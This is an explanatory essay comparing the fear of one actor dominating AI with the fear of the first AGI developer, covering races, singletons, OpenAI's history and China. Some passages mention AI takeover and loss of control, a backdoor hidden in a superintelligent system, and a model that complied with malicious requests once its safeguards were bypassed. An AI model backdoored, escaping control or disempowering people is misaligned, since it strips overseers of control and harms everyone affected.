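# Fear of One Actor Dominating AI and Fear of the First AGI Developer: How the Two Risks Are Weighed

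## What the two fears are and how they differ

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often treat its development as a race, above all between the United States and China, and between the few companies that build the most capable systems. These arguments involve two fears. The fear of domination is that a single country or organisation, usually a rival, will control a transformative technology and use it to control everyone else. The fear of the pioneer is that whoever builds human-level AI first, friend or rival, will gain a lead large enough to take power over everybody. A person can hold both fears, but they support different policies, because the obvious response to a dangerous rival is to get ahead of it, and whoever gets ahead becomes the pioneer that the second fear is about.

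In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that a US House armed services committee was already urging the country to win an "AI race" in 2020. It was unclear then whether winning would bring power over the whole world or an ordinary economic advantage. By his account, the idea that it would bring world power became prominent only in 2024.

### The basic terms

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some writers use a stricter definition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals independently over long periods. The definition affects who counts as first, because a developer could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, and two developers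 could each claim to have won.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term roughly this way in *Superintelligence* (2014), which is also the source of much of the debate's vocabulary.

An intelligence explosion might take a developer quickly from AGI to superintelligence. This is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI. Human researchers then no longer limit the pace, and each system helps build a better successor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why many people expect this to magnify small leads. If the speed of progress depends on how good a developer's best AI is at research, the developer with the better AI also improves faster, so its lead grows.

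In a toy calculation, two developers follow the same path, one a year behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), the capability gap widens even though the follower stays exactly one year behind. After a year, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. After 21 months, the leader's capability has doubled three times, to eight times its starting level, while the follower, nine months into its first doubling, has not yet reached twice that starting level. The leader is then more than four times as capable as the follower. Nobody knows whether AI research would accelerate like this, or for how long before shortages of chips or energy slowed it down.

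Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means "sufficient to enable" whoever holds it "to achieve complete world domination". Being much more powerful than one's opponents is not enough. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is always relative to the opponents of the day, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. It also says that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

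Having such an advantage is also different from using it. After 1945 the United States alone had the atomic bomb, but it did not use that lead to rule the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* discusses this case and reports Bostrom's reasons why human powers hold back, such as people's reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Bostrom thinks that many of these restraints would not apply to an artificial system acting for itself. But the fear of the first developer is usually about people who direct such a system, and it is harder to say how far the restraints would bind them.

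If the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it, the result may be what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and could effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton. A democratic world republic whose people pursue their own aims could also be one, as could a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. A lead in AI is only one route to a singleton. Bostrom also describes a gradual route, in which a shared moral code spreads because those who follow it favour one another, until almost everyone finds it worth adopting.

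The word "singleton" is therefore neutral, and Bostrom sees a case for and against one. A good singleton could stop arms races and other coordination failures that separate powers may never solve. A bad one would lack the ordinary remedies for bad government, because no society would be outside its control. When a single state ruins itself today, its neighbours can overtake it, its people can leave, ideas can come in from abroad, and reformers can copy more successful societies. Bostrom adds that a bad singleton with good enough surveillance might last indefinitely.

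### Four points of difference

The two fears differ in what triggers the harm. In the fear of domination, the harm comes from holding the technology, however the holder got it. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and argues that this share, combined with concentrated talent, data and ownership of models, creates barriers that mid-sized economies cannot overcome alone. That concern would apply even if nobody ever built AGI. In the fear of the first AGI developer, the harm comes from arriving first, so a company with a modest share of the market could be dangerous, even to a much larger company that arrived second and could be helpless.

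The fears also differ in whom they are about. People who fear domination usually fear a rival. In the most common version, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, an authoritarian state uses its advantage to entrench its rule over the world and end free elections. But a mid-sized democracy may also worry about depending on an ally. The fear of the first AGI developer applies even when that developer is on one's own side. Amadori and colleagues observe that the winner of a race might not stay internally stable, since whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert the political and military authorities above them. They call this a "snap coup", and their example is a single engineer who hides a backdoor in the system.

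The two risks also differ in speed. Domination can build up over decades, through factories, standards, patents and dependence on a supplier, which gives the people affected time to invest, form alliances or pass laws. A seizure of power by the first developer would probably have to be quick, before anyone else caught up or stepped in. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, speculates that the first project to reach superintelligence might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing the same technology. Legislatures, courts and elections work too slowly to respond to such events unless someone has prepared in advance.

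The two fears lead to different remedies. Someone who fears a rival's domination will want to compete with the rival and contain it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the view that a country should race implies that it should prioritize avoiding rules that slow its own AI development and trying to slow its competitor's. Someone who fears the first developer will want to slow down, share control, or constrain whoever is ahead. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes a version of sharing that leaves development with corporations but encourages people in many countries to own shares in them, under stronger corporate governance and a framework set by government.

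A remedy for one fear can make the other worse. A country that hurries to deny AGI to a rival brings forward the day when somebody has it alone. If it instead slows down because it distrusts every first developer, including its own, it gives the rival more time. Most of the practical disagreement about an AI race comes from this conflict.

### Where they overlap

A decisive lead in AI is one route to domination, so an authoritarian rival that is about to reach AGI first will raise both fears. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. Countries that grow at the same steady exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating after AGI, a leader can pull away, as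 the developer does in the toy calculation above. Davidson concludes that the leader could end up producing more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tries hard to do so. He sets aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent this.

In this scenario, an actor reaches AGI early and then accumulates enough power to dominate others. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until a rival can no longer catch up. But a country that controlled the supply of advanced chips, or a company that owned the platforms on which all other businesses ran, could also gain great power over others with AI well short of AGI.

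Both fears assume that some human group ends up in command. Loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they built, is therefore a separate risk. Amadori and colleagues identify whether humans keep control as the main dividing line between people who expect the first superintelligence to make its owner supreme and people who expect it to disempower or kill everyone, including its owner. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. Loss of control still affects how the two fears compare, because haste is widely thought to make it more likely.

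### Two questions and four positions

Arguments for racing usually merge several claims. Mateusz separates four: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage; that it would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it; that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment; and that trying remains its best option even after other countries react. In their list of assumptions behind racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly separate the claim that controlling AGI gives a decisive advantage from the claim that a nation's security depends on who obtains it. A person can accept either of these two claims without the other, so there are four possible positions.

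| | It matters who is first | It does not matter who is first |
|---|---|---|
| **Being first is decisive** | Race to win | Stop anyone from getting there alone |
| **Being first is not decisive** | Compete over the long run | Treat it as ordinary competition |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote one of the best-known arguments for racing to win. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that authoritarians could use it to conquer the world. A US congressional commission took a similar position that year, recommending a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

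People who want to stop anyone from reaching AGI alone share Aschenbrenner's estimate of the stakes but trust no single winner. For them, "it does not matter who is first" means that every lone developer is unacceptable. They do not necessarily want many competing AGI projects. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum post, argues for an international project with a monopoly on AGI development, designed so that the leading country cannot become a dictatorship. Bostrom had described the underlying idea twenty years earlier, writing that a singleton created before a breakthrough might distribute benefits more fairly than one that a single state or group forms afterward.

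In the bottom row, no one gains a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to call this kind of competition a race, because they argue that a race needs a defined end state and that nobody runs "a GDP race". The loser can catch up later or join with others against the winner. The question is then who holds the technology over the years, rather than who gets it first, and those who think this matters a great deal will compete over the long run for chips, talent and industrial capacity. The Oxford Martin blueprint's concern about computing power fits here, although the blueprint proposes a partnership of several countries in response.

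The last position treats AI as one more powerful technology over which firms and countries compete for profit and growth. It overlaps with what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over much of the work people now do but will not let one power defeat all the others. Its supporters hold a broad range of opinions, and some expect mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of wealth. A person can therefore reject the idea of a decisive lead and still fear domination at home.

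Few people answer either question with a plain yes or no. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that being first is decisive may still want to guard against it, and then has to decide how.

### One company, one year ahead

Suppose a company in the reader's country builds AGI a year before anyone else, and the system does what its makers intend.

Someone who mainly fears domination by a hostile rival would see this as good news, because the rival does not have AGI and there is a year in which to widen the gap. They would still worry about losing the lead, since spies might steal the model or the rival might catch up through its own research. A citizen of the rival country who reasoned the same way would see an emergency.

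The fear of the first AGI developer starts with who controls the company. According to Forethought's note, the developers of the first AGI have to decide whom it will obey, which by default would be the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. If it obeys the chief executive, autocracy is likely, according to the note, provided the company's lead grows large enough for it to govern in effect. If it obeys the board, the chief executive might still outwit the members, collude with them or ignore them. Even if none of this happened, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society. These risks are no smaller when the company is domestic.

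The government above the company does provide some check on it. The government starts with far more physical force, can watch what the company does, and can take it over or threaten to. For this reason, Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a state project to become a de facto world government. But if officials notice the danger only after the system has become superintelligent, they may have little left to threaten the company with.

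What the company gains from the year depends on how the intelligence explosion unfolds. Forethought also lists the possibility that bottlenecks hold up progress, competitors soon catch up, and the effects on the world arrive slowly enough for governments to cope. In that case, the company would gain little beyond a large profit that year. If progress is instead fast and sustained, and needs little from outside the company, that year could determine who governs.

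Forethought expects that the government would step in hastily and without involving other countries. After a state takeover, the chief executive would no longer be the person to fear, but a single state would hold the only AGI in the world. Other countries might threaten war, or refuse to supply parts needed for chipmaking, until they received a copy of the model.

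## The case for getting to AGI before a rival

The best-known advocates of reaching AGI first agree that a lone developer could gain enough power to rule over everyone else. They want that developer to be on their own side. Their argument has five premises:

1. Whoever controls AGI while others do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Someone will build AGI soon.
3. A rival is trying to build it first, or will try.
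4. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
5. Racing raises one's own chance of winning.

The claim that AGI is decisive comes from the fear of the first AGI developer, because it is about what getting there first makes possible. The claim that a rival's victory would be much worse comes from the fear of one actor dominating AI. The other three claims are predictions about technology and how governments and companies will behave, and a person with either fear could accept them.

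The argument depends on two fears, that AGI would let one actor dominate and that a rival would be more dangerous in that position. If AGI were not decisive, a country could recover from coming second, so it would have little reason to skip months of safety testing to come first. If AGI were decisive but every lone winner were equally dangerous, racing would change only who held the power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the argument, distinguish a self-interested version from a moral one. The self-interested version holds that any foreign state with a decisive advantage threatens a country's security, whatever its form of government, so China can make this argument as well as the United States can. The moral version depends on the further claim that one side's victory would be better for the world, for example because democracies are less likely to abuse such power. Most of the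 American advocates discussed below rely on the moral version or on both.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the strategic logic of racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
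| **One's own country holds back** | 3 for each | 0 for one's own country, 4 for the rival |
| **One's own country races** | 4 for one's own country, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

A country that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs overstate the prize and understate the danger, so they lower the payoff for winning alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1. Racing then brings no gain against a rival that holds back, but it is still better than holding back against a rival that races (1 instead of 0).

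Advocates also argue that racing would bring the benefits of AGI sooner, since AGI that worked as intended could cure diseases and speed up economic growth. They add that safety research may need highly capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, in which case a slower pace would delay that research too.

### Aschenbrenner's early statement

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain how a technological lead can decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology.

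He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. He also thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them, by locating submarines with better sensors, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and shooting down the remaining missiles. The Gulf War offers little support for this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

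In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to begin an all-out effort once the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI". He thought it could succeed by outbuilding the United States and stealing American technology. China could already make chips of the generation Nvidia used for its A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. American companies were ahead in algorithms, but he considered their security so poor that China could steal the key ideas, or copy a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion.

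Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese victory would be much worse because it might be permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and revolts, but robotic soldiers and police could obey one leader perfectly. He favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes, and he says his argument does not depend on American values being superior. He also admits that anyone with such power would be terribly tempted to use it, and puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition.

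Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would also improve safety. A country two months ahead of its rival would rush through the intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to pause for six months at a critical point, for instance, or to move much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He has little faith in a treaty as an alternative. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating would have changed little, but a country that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would offer China a deal only when it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

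This plan requires China to take no action while it loses the race. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for a first strike, and he intends the offer partly to prevent one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait for the offer. They also point out that a lead improves safety only if the government in charge wants to use it for that purpose, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

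### Racing as government policy

In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, a government programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" it. The original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison suggests a much larger role for the state in work that private companies now lead. That change matters to anyone who fears the first AGI developer, because it would put AGI and the armed forces under the same authority.

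The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory by the United States and its allies imperative. The administration also promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and, as Rendall and colleagues report, it has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and would stay ahead.

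Neither the plan's title nor Trump's slogan mentions AGI. A government could define winning as selling the most chips and the best models, without believing that the first AGI will decide who rules the world. The administration has also allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this and other loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. If officials thought that AGI was close and would be decisive, it would be odd for them to let the main rival buy the hardware for it.

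### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI, rather than the United States alone. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that the coalition secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the equipment they need. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who quotes the proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars*, calls it a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

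Amodei says the coalition's advantage might at first be only temporary, but he hopes it could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious competitor left. North (2025), in a commentary on the essay, doubts that better AI in the West would have this effect. He thinks authoritarian governments could do a great deal with primitive AI, at home and abroad. He also notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of sharing civilian nuclear technology that Amodei takes as a model, did not end the military stand-off.

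Amodei later put the danger of falling behind more strongly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He imagines a data centre containing the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to weapons research, and so on. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

In the same essay, Amodei applies part of the fear of the first developer to his own side. He writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI, and that each needs checks. Members of the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for their own citizens, and states that are not natural allies could join if they met its standards. The Decoder reported that in a January 2026 essay he had already absolutely ruled out domestic mass surveillance and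 propaganda for democracies, and had worried about too few "fingers on the button" of autonomous weapons. These conditions make his version of the argument more demanding than Aschenbrenner's. They also depend on compliance by the coalition's strongest member, which would have the most power to ignore them.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could turn out by the time the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. They differ in whether the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models.

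In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with a major new capability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. More countries want to join the American side because it is ahead, and their support helps it stay ahead. The United States also gains leverage to bring China into agreements on AI.

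In the second scenario, the United States loosens its controls or leaves the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces. Its military hackers break into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres in many countries, especially poorer ones, and offer models that are less capable but cheap and good enough. The CCP gains influence over those markets.

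Anthropic warns in its introduction that Chinese firms might overtake American ones, but in this second scenario Chinese models remain slightly behind, and the harm comes from faster adoption and wider distribution. The scenario mostly reflects the fear of one actor dominating AI. Anthropic is also wary of the word "race", because it wrongly suggests a finish line at which one side wins for good. It expects a continuing contest, but also says that the most capable models will matter most and that the chance to secure a long lead may not last.

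Anthropic makes a safety argument close to Aschenbrenner's. It says that if American and Chinese laboratories are nearly level, they will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, and reports that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

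The scenarios are useful illustrations of what is at stake, but they leave out plausible cases in which China catches up despite strict controls, China falls behind under loose ones, or an American company or official misuses the 24-month lead. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it is one of the few companies whose lead the proposed policies would protect.

### Three reasons for wanting a lead

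A country may want to be ahead to dominate, to stop anyone else from dominating, or to have time to be careful. The advocates above often give more than one of these reasons, but the reasons call for different policies.

A country that wants to dominate must gain a decisive lead and keep it. The Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance" comes closest to this, although the phrase could refer mainly to markets. Amodei's coalition would also dominate, at least for a time, because it would be militarily superior and set the terms on which others could join. He defends this as a way to protect democracies and spread the benefits, but that would not reassure a government that did not want to join.

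Preventing a rival's dominance is a more modest aim than seeking one's own. In its statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic said that democracies must lead and that authoritarian countries must not use AI to establish global military dominance. A lead could prevent that, but so could an enforceable agreement that nobody builds AGI, or a balance in which both sides have it and neither can defeat the other. If the rival stopped trying to build AGI, this reason for hurrying would disappear, but a country seeking dominance would still want to continue.

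People who want time for caution value a lead because it lets the country ahead slow down without being overtaken. They therefore care about the gap between the two sides rather than the speed of either. Slowing a rival down, for example by denying it chips, can widen the gap without bringing AGI any closer. Speeding up at home also widens it, but leaves less time overall to solve the safety problems. A lead makes a country safer only if the country uses some of it to slow down, and it can no longer use that time to dominate anyone. Semafor summarises Amodei's advice of January 2026 as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These two goals are likely to conflict most sharply when AGI is close.

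### Is China racing to AGI?

For American advocates, the rival is almost always China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing to AGI if the goal of getting there first mainly drives its decisions about advanced AI. Heavy spending and excellent models are not enough.

Anthropic argues in detail that the CCP wants China to be the leading AI power. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and some of its largest chip programmes began years before the American export controls. Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with the US armed forces and eventually surpass them. China's military is already buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

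Chinese laboratories have also gone to great lengths to stay near the frontier. According to Anthropic, some train models on restricted American chips, which they get through smuggling or use remotely in foreign data centres. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and training their own models on them. After DeepSeek's rise, Amodei told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones at or near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get.

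All this is good evidence of rivalry and of the laboratories' ambition, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. According to Anthropic, Beijing's "AI+" initiative prioritizes spreading AI through the economy and the state, and AI that acts in the physical world. Those priorities would suit a country preparing for a long competition in which the first AGI is not decisive. China is also short of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. If so, Beijing would find it hard to win a short race to AGI, even if it wanted to.

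Other researchers see little sign of a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that companies let anyone download many of the best models, none of which would be likely in a real race. Rendall and colleagues add that there is far less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, examined public rhetoric, investment and the concentration of resources, and found no support for the view that China is pursuing such a race.

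Some of these signs may be changing. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones to themselves. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public evidence also cannot rule out a secret programme, although one large enough to win would probably need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be difficult to hide. So far, there is stronger evidence of intense competition in AI than of a Chinese state race to AGI.

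Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. OpenAI, for example, argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition overstated a foreign danger.

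An advocate's self-interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The export controls that Anthropic wants would hold back its competitors, but Amodei has also called for binding regulation that would let the government block his own company's models. Anthropic in turn questions the motives of critics in China, saying that those who call export controls futile are mainly officials and state media who probably hope to influence American policy.

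Aschenbrenner's argument could still hold despite all of this, because it needs only his prediction that China would join the race once its leaders understood what AGI meant. But their decision may depend partly on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way becomes widespread. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, the United States would gain nothing by racing while China held back, and if China then joined in, each country would end up with 1 instead of 3.

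## The case that the first AGI developer is a danger whoever it is

Most American advocates of racing fear the government of China, but the founders of OpenAI feared Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory trying to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. That December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI.

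These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own blog posts. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails include no reply from DeepMind, so they are better evidence of what Musk feared than of what DeepMind intended.

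The founders' first remedy was to spread the technology widely. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wrote in a draft reply to *Wired* magazine that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. But the remedy had limits from the start. Under Altman's original plan, five people (himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires) would have decided how to use the technology whenever it was not obvious what was best for the world. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use it to build an unsafe system. That worry was reasonable, but sharing less would remove openness as a check on OpenAI as it became powerful.

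### The dispute over an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI (2024) published its account of what happened next, with the emails, while defending itself against Musk in court. By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Fear of China also played a part. Musk forwarded a news report about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and finally to a government project, with question marks for the date.

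Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September 2017 they told Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", while OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. They shared this fear, but thought it would be foolish to prevent it by giving Musk the same opportunity.

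Parts of their email would apply to any company close to AGI. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, and a threat to resign would no longer restrain its leader. They feared a dictatorship but had almost helped to make one possible by avoiding the subject of control. They admitted that they had avoided it partly because it seemed hubristic to think about success and partly because they were thinking about their financial returns.

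They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. He left in February 2018. OpenAI had an obvious interest in choosing emails that made Musk look bad, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same message and describes the affair as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

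### The promise to step aside

In January 2018 Brockman urged his colleagues to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that they should accept losing rather than risk destroying the world in a close race. OpenAI put a similar idea into the charter it published that year. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the charter also commits OpenAI to avoiding an undue concentration of power.

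This was an unusual promise for a company to make, and it had large gaps. OpenAI alone would judge whether a competitor was safe enough and close enough. The charter also says that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would achieve too little, so the company had to keep racing until the promise took effect. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount, Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI agents smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". OpenAI kept competing, though the two-year condition would arguably have applied if it had believed Anthropic could build such agents by then and had trusted Anthropic's values.

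Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside for anyone. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had not clearly withdrawn its promise to step aside, but it is hard to see who could enforce it. Altman's remedy is now close to the one he favoured in 2015. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

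OpenAI has also moved away from its nonprofit origins. In 2019 it set up a company with capped profits under the nonprofit's control, and it has since restructured again. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. Claims Journal (2026) put the company's value at more than $500 billion in February 2026 and noted that the new structure makes a stock market listing possible, which would add to the pressure to make money for shareholders. The nonprofit survives as a foundation with an endowment that OpenAI estimates at $130 billion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to ensure that the charity's assets serve their intended purpose. Unlike the promise to step aside, these concessions involve someone outside the company.

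Fear of the first AGI developer also led to the founding of more companies that might become it. OpenAI was founded to counter Google. Its other founders refused to give Musk control, and in 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. New entrants also made the competition more expensive. Just before OpenAI's launch in 2015, Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Altman also heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits. The strategy partly worked, since Google did not develop advanced AI alone, but nobody can know whether AGI would be further away if OpenAI had never existed.

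### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

OpenAI's founders worried about particular people, whereas Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence endangers whichever state wins it, even if its leaders mean well. They assume for the sake of argument, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence is coming and would be decisive, and argue that racing is a mistake on those assumptions.

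They identify two assumptions, that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over states without it, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to increase military power suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still threaten nuclear retaliation is not defenseless.

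Katzke and Futerman conclude that a racing state faces three dangers in turn: war with another great power before it finishes the project, loss of control over the system, and, if the system obeys, the collapse of checks on power at home. The state must escape all three to win in any worthwhile sense. They give no probabilities, but even a state with an 80 per cent chance of escaping each danger would have only about a 50 per cent chance of escaping all three.

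### Would a race start a war?

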